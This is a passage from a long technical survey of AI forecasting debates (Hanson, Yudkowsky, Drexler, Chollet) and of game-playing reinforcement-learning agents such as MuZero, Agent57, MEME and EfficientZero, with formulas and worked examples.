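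Hanson thought the human brain, which is both strong and broad, was the best evidence. Yudkowsky held that humans have a better architecture than chimpanzees and that this matters a lot. He recalled Hanson calling this a one-time gain that let people accumulate culture. One reader, Peter McCluskey, sided with Hanson and cited Joseph Henrich's book *The Secret of Our Success*. According to McCluskey's summary, three-year-old children do slightly worse than three-year-old chimpanzees on most parts of tests resembling IQ tests, and do better only at learning from others. If so, much of the human advantage comes from learning what other people know, which would be a problem for anyone who treats human knowledge as dispensable. But it would also mean that one fairly specific change in learning ability had enormous effects, which is close to what Yudkowsky believes.

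According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), examples of big innovations that greatly improved a system's performance might change Hanson's mind, and evidence of important differences in architecture between human and other primate brains would particularly influence him. He also wanted to see more work tracking the automation of American jobs over time.

### Drexler on general methods and general agents

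Yudkowsky and Hanson both asked whether progress would lead to one dominant system. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, an engineer best known for his writing on nanotechnology, separated that question from the pace of progress. He argued that AI could quickly become very capable across the board without anyone building a single general agent.

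Drexler starts from the difference between learning and competence. We call a child intelligent for learning quickly and an expert intelligent for solving hard problems. An expert who lost the ability to form new memories could still solve those problems, although people usually learn and perform with the same brain. AI developers routinely separate the two by running a learning algorithm and then releasing a fixed program that no longer contains it. AlphaZero's learning method is likewise separate from its trained networks. A fully general learning algorithm, he writes, would "enable but not entail" any particular competence, because nobody has the time, information and computing power to train it on everything.

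His argument for fast progress concerns research and development:

1. Advances in AI will allow people to automate and speed up all human tasks, step by step.
2. The parts of AI research that people still do are human tasks.
3. Therefore advances in AI will allow people to automate and speed up all of AI research.

Each improvement would then help to produce the next. Drexler points out that this doesn't require a machine that rewrites itself. One program might search for better network designs while a second tests the results and a third designs chips. Together they could supply a growing range of what he calls services, including the development of new services. At a workshop that January, Drexler (2019) said in *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* that the automated development of services is itself general intelligence.

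Suppose engineers need a month to train a program for a new task, and a better method cuts this to a day. They can then add about 30 programs a month instead of one, so the range of tasks that AI can do grows about 30 times as fast, although each program is as narrow as before. In that case, Yudkowsky could be right about the speed of progress, and Hanson could be right that no single system would be responsible for it. The narrowness of AlphaZero's networks would then be a poor reason to expect slow progress.

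The argument is valid, but its first premise includes most of what a sceptic would dispute, because anyone who doubts that AI can automate every human task will not accept that it can automate every research task. Drexler makes no assumption about how fast the automation proceeds, so his model allows for very fast progress but does not predict a date. He conceded that in 2019 people still had to define what the automated searches should look for, and that they would have to supply fundamental new ideas for some time.

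AlphaZero supports only part of his view, since most tasks in an economy lack the exact rules that its method needs. If training on many tasks made a network better at each of them through transfer, one broad network could also be cheaper than hundreds of narrow ones, which would give developers a reason to build it.

Drexler partly anticipated this. His favourite example was translation, where the best system might need deep knowledge of history, psychology and chemistry but would only turn one text into another. A network with very broad knowledge is therefore compatible with his view. He had also argued that general agents, which plan and act across many areas, would offer no compelling value. That claim would be harder to defend if such agents turned out to be the most useful way to provide broad services.

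### Chollet on skill and intelligence

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), by François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, raised the more basic objection that great skill at a game may be very weak evidence of intelligence. When a person plays chess well, we reasonably infer that they are intelligent, because nobody is born knowing chess and they must have used a general ability to learn it. The inference fails for a machine that became good at chess in some other way. In 1973, the AI pioneer Allen Newell thought that chess involved planning, reasoning and several kinds of learning. Deep Blue later won without most of them, and its builders learned little that applied beyond similar games.

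According to Chollet, developers can "buy" skill by building in knowledge, as IBM did with Deep Blue, or by supplying enormous amounts of practice. He describes a program that stores situations along with good responses, and handles each new situation by looking up the most similar stored one. With enough examples it could master any video game, but it would understand nothing and would fail as soon as the game changed.

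Chollet's real-world example was OpenAI Five, a program that beat top players at the video game Dota 2 after practising for the equivalent of 45,000 years. It played a restricted version of the game with 16 of the more than 100 characters. Within days of OpenAI letting the public play against it, people who were not champions found ways to beat it reliably. Chollet also noted that, as far as he knew, AlphaGo and AlphaZero had no uses outside board games.

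He proposed to define intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. In simplified form, each task adds the following to a system's score:

value of the task × skill reached × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

The score is an average over a chosen range of tasks and over the different ways training might go. Priors are the information about the task that the system has before training. Experience is the relevant new information it receives during training. Generalisation difficulty measures how far the task goes beyond the system's priors and experience.

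To put numbers on these quantities, Chollet uses the length of computer programs. Let H(S) be the length of S, the shortest program that does the task well enough. Let H(S | X) be the length of the shortest program that produces S when it can make use of X. Then:

priors = [H(S) − H(S | untrained system)] / H(S)

experience = sum over all training steps of [H(S | system) − H(S | system and new data)] / H(S)

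generalisation difficulty = H(S | untrained system and T) / H(S)

Here T is the shortest program that does as well as possible on the training examples. If T does well on the test, the generalisation difficulty is zero, because the test requires nothing new.

Suppose S is 1,000 bits long. Given the untrained system, 800 bits are still missing, so the priors are 0.2. Given T as well, 400 bits are missing, so the generalisation difficulty is 0.4. A quick learner reaches the required skill with a total experience of 0.4. If the value and the skill are both 1, its score is 0.4 / (0.2 + 0.4), or about 0.67. A slow learner has to meet the same information several times before absorbing it, and each repeat counts as experience because the information is still new to that learner. If its experience adds up to 1.8, its score is 0.4 / (0.2 + 1.8), or 0.2. The quick learner scores over three times as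 much, although both end up equally skilled.

Chollet's definition applies to the method, which he calls the intelligent system, and not to the trained network, which is only a "skill program". Taken literally, his formula gives AlphaZero a score near zero for chess, and would do so even if AlphaZero had mastered it in ten practice games instead of 44 million. The formula does not count how long a program takes to run, so a very short program can play perfect chess by checking every possible continuation, even if this would take longer than the age of the universe. Such a program needs only the rules and a search procedure, and AlphaZero has both before training begins. Its priors are therefore close to 1 and the generalisation difficulty is close to 0.

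The formula thus leaves out the difficulty of chess, which is that a player who knows the rules has all the information but lacks the time to work through it. AlphaZero turned the rules into good judgement that a computer can use within seconds. Chollet acknowledged that his formula covers only efficiency with information, and suggested that other researchers could add efficiency with computation. No general procedure exists for finding the shortest program for a task either, so in practice the formula serves as a guide to designing tests.

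Chollet's proposal is a valuable guide. He insists that neither the system nor its developers should know the test tasks in advance. The General Game Playing contest met this condition, but the standard Atari games do not, because every developer knows which games will be used. He suggests training a program on one game, then measuring how much practice it needs to master new variants that an independent referee has kept secret. For example, a program trained on Dota 2 could then learn League of Legends.

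He also built his own test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which has 1,000 coloured-grid puzzles, 200 of them secret. Each puzzle gives about three examples of a grid before and after some change, such as completing a symmetrical pattern, and the solver must apply the same change to a new grid. The puzzles rely on ideas that people have from early childhood, such as objects, small numbers and simple geometry.

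The dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that efficient learning is all people mean by intelligence, but agrees that it is one sign of intelligence. Chollet himself says that other definitions may be valid.

The larger problem for forecasting is that AI need not be intelligent in Chollet's sense to have large effects. He agrees that skill is the right measure when we only want a person or machine to do a particular task. If developers can cheaply build systems that are skilled at thousands of tasks, AI could change the economy while scoring badly on his measure. His argument is much stronger against the claim that AlphaZero brought us closer to a machine that copes with unfamiliar problems. The results gave little evidence for that claim, because DeepMind tested each network on the game it had practised.

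### Predictions that later events could test

Yudkowsky's view implied that simple designs would keep overtaking specialised ones in new fields, often without human examples, and that one laboratory might get far ahead. If a simple design became broadly capable by learning from an enormous amount of human writing, that would support what he said about architecture but count against the idea that human knowledge is dispensable.

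Hanson's view implied that leads would be short, many firms would compete, and systems would become more complicated as they took on more tasks. He would be wrong if a few general innovations produced large gains across much of the economy. The number of leading firms would be weaker evidence, since competitors can also keep up by quickly copying one big innovation.

Drexler expected AI to take over more and more of AI research. He also expected broad, highly capable services to appear before highly capable general agents. The first prediction is fairly easy to check, but the second is harder because a company can sell the same system both as a service that answers questions and as an agent that acts for its users.

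Chollet made the most precise forecasts. He expected programs trained with huge amounts of practice to stay brittle when a game changed, and existing machine learning, including deep learning, to make no real progress on ARC. He also expected that a program able to solve ARC at a human level could learn a wide range of human tasks from a few demonstrations. He called these claims about ARC highly speculative and warned that they might prove wrong, as Newell's hopes for chess had, especially if someone found a way to solve the puzzles without intelligence.

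## MuZero plans without being given the rules, 2019

AlphaZero's search depends on a simulator, a program that applies the rules of the game. The simulator works out the position after each move, lists the legal moves there, and determines when the game is over and who has won. Such a program is easy to write for chess, but nobody can write an exact one for the situations a household robot or an office assistant would face. Atari games do have an exact simulator, the software that imitates the console, but in the standard test the agent receives little more than the screen and the score.

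Before 2019, the best methods for board games and Atari were different. The strongest board-game programs searched with a simulator. The strongest Atari agents, successors of DQN, learned values or policies directly, without predicting the next screen. Some groups had trained networks to predict future screens and used those predictions to plan, but their agents scored worse. Much of what such a network has to predict is irrelevant to playing well.

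In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) introduced MuZero, which combines a search like AlphaZero's with a learned model in place of a simulator. The model learns to predict only what the search needs.

### Three functions in place of a simulator

MuZero consists of three functions, all of them neural networks:

s⁰ = h(o₁, …, oₜ)

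rᵏ, sᵏ = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ)

pᵏ, vᵏ = f(sᵏ)

The representation function h turns the observations so far (o) into a hidden state s⁰, a block of numbers. For Atari, h takes the last 32 screens and the last 32 actions, and the hidden state is 256 grids of 6 by 6 numbers. The dynamics function g takes a hidden state and an imagined action a, and returns a predicted reward r and the next hidden state. The prediction function f gives a policy p and a value v for any hidden state, as AlphaZero's network does for a board position.

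Suppose the agent is playing Ms. Pacman. The search begins when h encodes the recent screens as s⁰, and from then on it works only with hidden states. Each simulation picks its actions by much the same scoring formula as AlphaZero's. This one first follows "left", which earlier simulations have already tried, so the tree already holds a predicted reward of 10 and a hidden state s¹. From s¹ it picks "up", which is new. The function g predicts a reward of 0 and a hidden state s², and f gives s² a value of 100. The search adds s² to the tree and updates its estimate for "left". With MuZero's Atari discount of 0.997, this simulation's estimate is

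10 + 0.997 × 0 + 0.997² × 100 = 109.4

If four earlier simulations through "left" averaged 90, the new average is 93.9. Unlike a chess result, an Atari score has no fixed range, so MuZero rescales the averages using the lowest and highest values in the tree. If those are 50 and 150, 93.9 becomes 0.44. The designers therefore don't have to tell the program how high each game's scores can go.

MuZero receives the list of legal moves for the current position, but not for the imagined positions after it. It could try an illegal move in those positions but rarely does, because the network learns to give almost no probability to moves that never occur in its training games. The search can also continue past the end of a game. Training treats a finished game as staying in its final state forever, so the network learns to keep predicting the same result. Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying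 MuZero Planning*, found that in Gomoku, where the first player to get five stones in a row wins, the predicted result stayed accurate for about ten moves past the end. In one search tree, the loser completed a row of five after the game was over, and the prediction did not change.

MuZero has no rules to search with, but it still needs a working copy of the game to practise on, which enforces the rules and determines the result. For each board game, 1,000 TPUs generated its training games. A robot practising in the real world could not collect experience nearly that fast.

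### Training over five imagined steps

Each training example is a situation from a stored game, together with the next five actions that MuZero actually took. The function h encodes the situation, g steps through the five actions, and f makes predictions at each of the six hidden states. The loss adds up the errors, with K = 5:

l = Σₖ₌₀ᴷ [ lʳ(uₜ₊ₖ, rᵏ) + lᵛ(zₜ₊ₖ, vᵏ) + lᵖ(πₜ₊ₖ, pᵏ) ] + c‖θ‖²

The first term compares the predicted reward with the real reward u. (It does not apply at k = 0, before any action.) The second compares the predicted value with a target z, and the third compares the predicted policy with the search's visit shares π. The last penalises large weights, as in AlphaZero. In board games, z is the final result. Atari games can last 30 minutes, so there z is the sum of the next ten rewards and the search's own value estimate ν for the situation reached, all discounted:

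zₜ = uₜ₊₁ + 0.997uₜ₊₂ + … + 0.997⁹uₜ₊₁₀ + 0.997¹⁰νₜ₊₁₀

Training adjusts all three functions together. If the value prediction at the fifth step is wrong, the correction passes back through every application of g and then through h. Both functions therefore learn to preserve the information that later predictions depend on.

No term in MuZero's loss compares a hidden state with a real board or screen. If clouds drift across the background of a video game without affecting play, a network trained to predict the next screen must learn how they move. MuZero can give the same hidden state to two screens that differ only in their clouds, because the rewards, values and best actions are the same.

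*The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, 2020) makes this idea precise. Two models are value equivalent for a given set of policies and value functions if they produce the same Bellman updates. A Bellman update is the reward plus the discounted value of what follows, much like DQN's training target. If an action in the real game earns 2 points and leads to a screen worth 10, the model only needs to predict 2 points and a hidden state worth 10.

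*Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) shows that, under a modest smoothness assumption, minimising a variant of MuZero's loss also minimises a measure of how far its model is from value equivalence. But the proof covers only the policy MuZero followed while collecting its data. Search is meant to find something better than the current policy, and the proof does not guarantee that the model predicts the alternatives accurately.

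### Results in board games and Atari

MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go, with both programs running 800 simulations per move. In Go it used a smaller network for each position, with 16 blocks of layers instead of AlphaZero's 20. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that MuZero's hidden state carries forward analysis from earlier in the tree, whereas AlphaZero analyses every position from scratch.

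On the 57 Atari games, MuZero reached a median human-normalised score of 2,041% and a mean of 4,999%. It trained on 20 billion frames per game, more than ten years of play, in 12 hours. The previous best agent, R2D2, had a median of 1,921% and a mean of 4,025% after training on 37.5 billion frames, and MuZero beat it in 42 games. MuZero scored 28,487% in Time Pilot but zero in Montezuma's Revenge, where DQN had also failed.

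A second version, MuZero Reanalyze, learns more from each frame. It searches situations from old games again with the latest network, which usually finds better moves, so the old experience yields better training targets without further play. These fresh policy targets make up 80% of the updates, and training uses each situation 20 times as often as before. With 200 million frames per game, a hundredth of what the main version used, Reanalyze reached a median of 731%. LASER, the best earlier agent at that amount of experience, had reached 431%. EfficientZero, a 2021 successor, needed far less play.

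MuZero trained a new network for every game. Most of the settings that changed did so between the two families of games.

| | Chess, shogi and Go | Atari |
|---|---|---|
| **Same in both** | | |
| Weights | New network for each game | New network for each game |
| Imagined steps in training (K) | 5 | 5 |
| Training steps | 1 million | 1 million |
| **Different** | | |
| Simulations per move | 800 | 50 |
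| Examples per training step (batch size) | 2,048 | 1,024 |
| Loss for values | Squared error | Cross-entropy |
| Rewards during play | None, so no reward term | Predicted at every step |
| Value target | Final result | Ten rewards, then the search's estimate |
| Discount | 1 | 0.997 |
| Observations given to h | Last 8 positions (100 in chess) | Last 32 screens and actions |

MuZero uses a different value loss because Atari scores vary so widely. It compresses the numbers with a reversible formula that turns 100 into about 9 and 10,000 into about 109, whereas DQN cut off large rewards. MuZero then predicts a probability for each whole number on the compressed scale. It is trained with cross-entropy, which compares probabilities and proved more stable than squared error.

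MuZero's inputs still contain a little knowledge of individual games. The chess network sees 100 past positions so that it can predict draws correctly, presumably because of the rule that allows a draw after 50 moves by each side without a capture or pawn move. The encoding of chess moves also has a place for pawn promotion. When the method appeared in *Nature* in December 2020, *MuZero* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2020) called it "a significant step forward" towards general-purpose algorithms. That seems a fair description of the method. Marcus had expected different kinds of task to need different machinery, but MuZero led in two kinds that had previously required quite different methods, although it kept AlphaZero's tree search and convolutional network.

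### How much the search contributes

In Go, MuZero trained with searches of about a tenth of a second. When Schrittwieser and colleagues allowed it up to ten seconds per move, it kept getting stronger and matched the strength AlphaZero gained from a perfect simulator. Longer searches helped much less in Atari, probably because MuZero's model of Atari was less accurate than its model of Go. Scores rose slightly up to about 100 simulations, then levelled off and eventually fell a little. MuZero already played Atari well when it followed its policy network without looking ahead.

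Search was still important during training. Schrittwieser and colleagues replaced MuZero's training objective with one like DQN's and removed the search, while keeping the network size and amount of training the same. In Ms. Pacman, this version learned more slowly and ended with a much lower score. Yet MuZero learned to play effectively with only six simulations per move in training, too few to try each of the eight possible actions once.

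Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, separated these effects on eight tasks, including Atari games, box-pushing puzzles, simulated robots and Go on a 9-by-9 board. They set a random network's score at 0% and full MuZero's at 100%. A version that looked only one step ahead when computing its training targets, and never searched to choose its actions, reached a median of 46.7%. Deeper search for the targets raised this to 68.5%. Also using search to choose actions during training raised it to 90.3%, and searching during the final test added the rest. Only 9-by-9 Go and Acrobot, in which the agent swings a two-part pendulum upright, benefited strongly from search during the final test.

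They also tested the common assumption that planning helps in unfamiliar situations. Agents trained on up to 100 mazes in a simplified Ms. Pacman and then played new ones. Searching with the learned model improved their scores very slightly. Even with a perfect simulator, they scored well below what an agent could reach by training on those mazes. Planning did little to make up for a policy and value function that did not carry over to the new mazes.

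### What the learned model represents

*Visualizing MuZero Models* (de Vries, Voskuil and colleagues, 2021) examined what MuZero had learned on MountainCar, a task in which a weak car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. The car's position and velocity describe the situation completely. MuZero's hidden states largely reproduced the map of positions and velocities, although the loss did not require this, but the map was distorted so that situations with similar values lay close together.

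De Vries and colleagues then compared two hidden states for the same moment. One came from encoding the real observation with h, the other from encoding an earlier observation and applying g with each action that followed. The two lay in quite different regions, because the loss does not require them to match. Both can still lead to the right value, so the difference isn't necessarily harmful, but what the network learns about one region may not help it in the other.

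In *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023), He, Moerland and colleagues examined the rewards that MuZero predicted in Breakout and two simple control tasks. The predictions were nearly exact for the next few steps but got worse further ahead, even when MuZero followed its own policy. They were worst for sequences of actions that MuZero rarely chose. He and colleagues then made the search treat all actions as equally likely and estimate values by playing random moves inside the model. This search failed completely in Breakout and in Lunar Lander, a spacecraft-landing task. The learned policy therefore saves time and also keeps the search among actions for which the model is reliable.

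Guei and colleagues found that MuZero learned a better model in board games. They trained it together with a decoder, a network that turns hidden states back into pictures. In Go and Gomoku, the decoded boards were accurate for several moves ahead but blurred by 20. In Breakout, the decoder often could not show the ball even for the current screen. In Go, errors in the predicted values partly cancelled when averaged over several positions, as happens in a tree search, and play kept improving with more simulations. In Breakout and Ms. Pacman, searches of several thousand simulations made play worse. The decoder added a training signal, so these models may represent the game better than the original MuZero does.

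MuZero's model thus seems to capture the consequences of sensible play much better than it captures the rules. A person who has learned how a knight moves can work out the result of a terrible knight move as easily as that of a good one. Knowing the rules in this way would also help with a new goal in the same game, such as trying to lose, but a model reliable mainly for the moves of a player trying to win would probably need retraining.

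Newer systems have similar weaknesses. In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) call a model faithful if its hidden state preserves everything about the real situation, and if the next hidden state it predicts matches the one it would get by taking the real step and encoding the result. They tested three recent systems on simple control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, and none was faithful. Two of them, DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2, could solve the tasks even though their predictions went wrong within a few steps, so high scores are poor evidence that an agent has learned how its environment works. MuZero was not tested, but TD-MPC2 trains with a closely related loss.

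### Chance and hidden information

Schrittwieser and colleagues give two limits. The first is that g is deterministic, so it predicts a single next state even when several are possible. Suppose that opening a door reveals a prize or a trap with equal probability, and the agent sees which it is before deciding whether to enter. Entering earns 10 if there is a prize, and walking away earns 0, so opening the door is worth 5 on average. A sensible agent enters only when it sees the prize, so every recorded entry earns 10 and the model learns to predict 10 for "open, then enter". The search may therefore choose the door over a guaranteed reward of 6.

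*Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) analyses this error and finds that MuZero still did surprisingly well in random environments. MuZero's prediction for the first action alone, here 5 for opening the door, is correct. If the agent usually walks away, its policy also makes the search less likely to follow the misleading branch.

Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, prove that a deterministic model can be enough to predict values one step ahead, even when the environment is random. They also show that MuZero's unmodified loss does not work for models that produce random outcomes. Suppose the real outcome is worth 0 or 10 with equal probability. A correct random model also produces 0 or 10, but independently of the real outcome, so it is wrong by 10 half the time and its average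 squared error is 50. A model that always predicts 5 has an average squared error of 25, so training favours it. The researchers correct for this by subtracting an estimate of the model's variance. With the correction, random models did better in some environments.

*Planning in Stochastic Environments with a Learned Model* introduced Stochastic MuZero, which models chance separately from the player's actions. It represents the situation after a player acts but before the chance event, such as a backgammon position before the next roll of the dice. It matched or exceeded the best earlier results in backgammon and the number puzzle 2048, and played Go as well as the original MuZero.

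The second limit is that MuZero does not directly handle games with hidden information, such as poker. Kubíček and Lisý (2025), in *Look-ahead Reasoning with a Learned Model in Imperfect Information Games*, explain why its search does not carry over. If a poker player holding two kings considers only futures that start from that hand, the imagined opponent will respond as if it knew about the kings. To avoid this, the search must cover every hand either player could hold, and in Texas hold'em each player has 1,326 possible hands.

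Kubíček and Lisý's program, LAMIR, learns a model of what both players know and groups similar situations to keep the search small. In large games, it won up to 80% of the time against an agent that trained alongside it but did not look ahead. LAMIR works only for games that, like Stratego, have no chance events, so it cannot yet play poker, where the deck is shuffled.

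## Agent57 and the falling cost of learning Atari, 2020 to 2026

MuZero's average score on Atari was about fifty times the human reference, yet in several games it learned almost nothing. Agent57, which DeepMind presented in 2020, has a lower average but was the first learning agent to beat the reference human in all 57 games. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues compare it with MuZero and with two agents from which it descends, R2D2 and Never Give Up:

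| | Agent57 | MuZero | R2D2 | Never Give Up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4,766% | 5,662% | 4,622% | 3,422% |
| Median | 1,933% | 2,382% | 1,936% | 1,360% |
| 5th percentile | 117% | 0.03% | 50% | 64% |
| Capped mean | 100% | 89.9% | 94.3% | 95.1% |
| Games above the human | 57 | 51 | 52 | 51 |

The fifth percentile is roughly an agent's score in its third-worst game. MuZero's is 0.03%, about what pressing buttons at random would score. The MuZero figures in this table are higher than the mean of 4,999% and median of 2,041% in the current version of Schrittwieser and colleagues' preprint. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues say they took their numbers from that preprint, so its figures may have been revised since.

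MuZero was the best agent in a typical game but the worst in the games it failed. Its capped mean, which counts every score above 100% as 100%, was 89.9%, equivalent to scoring 100% in 51.25 of the 57 games. It beat the human in 51, so it averaged only about 4% in the other six. Never Give Up also fell short in six games but averaged about 53% in those.

These failures have two main causes. In Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall!, an agent may need hundreds of correct actions before it receives any reward, so it has no rewards to learn from unless it explores persistently. In Skiing and Solaris, rewards arrive long after the actions that earned them, so the agent has to work out which actions mattered.

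### How Agent57 works

Never Give Up, an earlier DeepMind agent, deals with the first problem by paying itself for novelty. It adds a bonus to the game's own rewards:

novelty bonus = novelty within the current game × min(max(α, 1), 5)

To measure novelty within a game, the agent compares the current screen with a memory of the screens it has seen since the game began. The bonus for a screen shrinks as the agent sees more screens like it, and the agent clears the memory before the next game. The multiplier α measures novelty over the whole of training. It is based on the errors of a network trained to predict the output of a second network, whose weights are random and fixed. The predictions are poor for unfamiliar screens and improve as those screens recur.

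Suppose the agent enters a room it hasn't visited in this game, and the first factor is 0.4. If it has rarely seen the room in training and α is 3, the bonus is 1.2. If it has visited the room in thousands of earlier games and α is 0.5, the formula raises α to 1 and the bonus is 0.4. The agent is therefore still rewarded for entering familiar rooms, which it must pass through to reach the rooms beyond them.

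A strong taste for novelty can ruin play in games that don't need it. Agent57, like Never Give Up, learns 32 policies that weigh the bonus differently:

total reward = game reward + β × novelty bonus

A policy with β = 0 is rewarded only for the score, while one with a large β mostly explores. Each policy also has its own discount factor, from 0.99 to 0.9999 in Agent57. The exploratory policies use lower discount factors because novelty bonuses arrive frequently, while the score-seeking policies use higher ones, which give more weight to distant rewards. All 32 policies share the same weights, and the network receives the policy's number as an input.

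Agent57's first change to this design is to predict the two kinds of reward with separate networks:

Q = Q(game) + β × Q(novelty)

Q is the predicted total of future reward for an action. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues prove that training the two parts separately gives the same result in theory as training one network on the sum. In practice, a single network learns poorly when the two rewards differ greatly in size. They tested this in an empty room of 15 by 15 squares containing one coin, which earns a reward of 1 and ends the game. A score-seeking policy should walk straight to the coin, while an exploratory one should avoid it and visit every other square. As the researchers raised the weight on novelty, the single network increasingly failed to learn to walk straight to the coin. Separate networks did much better. They also raised the agent's score from the level of random play to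 nearly optimal in Surround, a game in which two players try to trap each other.

The second change is a rule for choosing among the policies. Never Give Up played all 32 equally often, even when most of them were useless for the game at hand. Agent57 treats the choice as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler who must decide which of several slot machines to play. Before each game it usually picks the policy with the highest value of

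average score in recent games + constant / √(number of recent games with this policy)

The second term favours policies that the agent has rarely tried, much like the bonus in AlphaZero's search. The copies of the agent that gather experience count only their last 160 games, because a policy that is useless early in training may become the best later. They also pick a policy at random half the time.

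The selector's choices differed a lot between games. In Skiing it soon settled on a high discount. In Hero it chose strong exploration and a low discount throughout. In Beam Rider and Crazy Climber it began with exploratory policies and moved towards score-seeking ones. A simpler third change doubled the length of the training sequences from 80 steps to 160, which helped most in Solaris.

### A more general method, or one that tunes itself?

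The selector adjusts two settings that designers normally fix in advance, the discount and the weight on novelty. Agent57 can therefore be described as 32 methods with a device for picking the right one, which beat the human in all 57 games by using different settings for each. Results with R2D2 support this description. R2D2 can beat the human in Skiing with a fixed discount of 0.9999, but that discount makes it unstable across the full set of games. A version of R2D2 with the selector and a range of discounts, but no novelty bonus, beat the human in 54 games, up from 52, and its mean and median scores were higher than Agent57's.

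This is still a gain in generality, because designers don't have to tune Agent57 for each game, which is the main benefit of a single general method. Agent57 uses the score to find the settings a game needs, and the games it plays while doing so count towards its training. The program Go-Explore also passed the human score in all the games, but Kapturowski, Campos and colleagues (2022) point out in *Human-level Atari 200x faster* that it relied on a way of simplifying screens that was highly specific to Atari. Researchers could at least try Agent57's novelty bonus outside Atari without redesigning it.

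How well Agent57 would do on a 58th game is much less certain. Its designers knew all 57 games, extended the range of discounts beyond Never Give Up's highest value, and compared versions of the agent on ten of the hardest games. DQN's designers had chosen their settings on five games and tested them on 44 others, but Agent57 had no untouched games, so its perfect record probably overstates how reliably the method would work on a new one. The record also counts the best average each agent reached during training, even if its play later got worse. Like DQN and MuZero, Agent57 trained a new network for every game, so the results are not evidence of transfer between games.

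### Skiing and 41 years of practice

In Skiing, the player steers downhill through a series of gates as fast as possible, and each missed gate adds five seconds. The game gives a single reward at the end, which is the total time as a negative number. With −17,098.1 for random play and −4,336.9 for the reference human, an agent that scores −5,000 has a human-normalised score of

(−5,000 + 17,098.1) / (−4,336.9 + 17,098.1) = 12,098.1 / 12,761.2 = 95%

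The units appear to be hundredths of a second, which would make the human's time 43.4 seconds and the perfect time 32.7. If so, each missed gate carries a 500-point penalty. An otherwise perfect player could miss two gates and still beat the human, but not three.

The discount matters because the penalty comes so late. If the agent misses a gate 600 decisions (40 seconds) before the finish, a discount of 0.99 shrinks the 500-point penalty to about 1 point, while a discount of 0.9999 leaves it at about 470. But a high discount makes the agent's estimates noisier because everything later in the run affects them, so the agent needs more games to average out the noise.

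Agent57 passed the human score in 51 games within 5 billion frames each. Skiing was the last and took 78 billion frames, which at 60 frames a second is about 41 years of continuous play, compared with two hours for the human tester. The Skiing result would count for very little under Chollet's definition of intelligence, which divides skill by the experience needed to acquire it.

### How good is the reference human?

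Researchers still use the scores of Mnih and colleagues' professional tester. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) lists the tester's scores for 26 games, including 30.5 in Breakout and 14.6 out of a possible 21 in Pong.

An agent can average a hundred times the human tester's score and still fall well short of the best people. According to *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an agent called LBC has a mean of 11,236% on the usual scale, where the tester's score is 100%, while the human world records have a mean of about 123,000%. When the records count as 100% and extreme scores are limited, LBC averages 77%, and no agent has reached 80%.

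Record-holders have practised far longer than two hours, but *GDI* (2021), which presents a rival Atari agent, notes that people set records within a few years or even months, while Agent57 needs decades of play to reach similar results. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues defend the tester's scores as a threshold for reasonable performance, which seems right. Passing that threshold in every game is good evidence that a method never fails completely, but not that its play is superhuman, especially in games like Breakout where the threshold is low.

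### MEME reaches the same goal in 75 days of play

Kapturowski and colleagues, a DeepMind team that included the Agent57 paper's first author, set out to beat the same human scores in the same 57 games with less experience. Their agent, MEME, needed 390 million frames per game, or about 75 days of play, compared with 78 billion for Agent57, a 200-fold reduction. The reduction for individual games ranged from 9-fold in Road Runner to 721-fold in Skiing, with a median of 35-fold. The Skiing figure implies about 108 million frames, or three weeks of play.

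Much of the gain came from letting new information spread faster. Like DQN, Agent57 computes its training targets with an older copy of the network, which delays the effect of new discoveries. MEME uses the current network instead. To keep training stable, it skips an update when the current network's estimate is already too far from the older copy's and the update would widen the gap. Suppose the older copy gives an action a value of 10, the current network gives it 13, and the permitted gap is 2. MEME would skip an update toward a target of 15 but use one toward 11, because that would narrow the gap.

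MEME also learns more from each game. Agent57 used a stretch of play to train only the policy that had produced it, whereas MEME uses it to train all 32 policies, giving half the weight to the one that played and spreading the other half over all 32. The policies predict totals of very different sizes, so MEME divides each one's errors by their typical size to keep those with large values from dominating. A deeper network and smoother policy updates also contribute to the improvement.

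### EfficientZero learns from two hours of play

A year earlier, a group led from Tsinghua University had trained an agent with far less game experience. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2021) introduced EfficientZero, a modified version of MuZero Reanalyze. The group tested it on Atari 100k, a benchmark of 26 games that allows 100,000 decisions per game. That is 400,000 frames, or 111 minutes of play, close to the human tester's two hours of practice.

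EfficientZero had a mean human-normalized score of 190.4% and a median of 116.0%. MuZero, which the team ran under the same limits, scored 56.2% and 22.7%. DQN, with 500 times as much experience, had a mean of 220% and a median of 95.9% on these games. EfficientZero started with random weights, whereas the human tester had a lifetime of experience with moving objects and presumably with other video games.

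EfficientZero makes three main changes to MuZero. The first is to encode the real next screen and train the predicted hidden state to resemble the result, which MuZero's loss does not do. This comparison supplies hundreds of numbers at every step, while a reward is a single number and is often zero. Ye and colleagues trained a decoder to turn predicted states back into pictures, and it recovered the basic contents of the screen only when the model had been trained with this comparison.

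The second change is that EfficientZero predicts the sum of the rewards over several steps, whereas MuZero has to predict the reward at each step. In Pong, it is easy to see that a player who stays still will miss an approaching ball, but hard to say on which step the point will be lost. The sum is enough to compare one line of play with another.

The third change reduces the reliance on rewards from old games. MuZero's value targets begin with the rewards that followed in a stored game, but an early game reflects bad play the agent would no longer choose. EfficientZero uses fewer of these rewards the older the game is, then runs a new search from the point where those rewards end.

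| Version | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Full EfficientZero | 190.4% | 116.0% |
| Without the check on hidden states | 88.1% | 34.0% |
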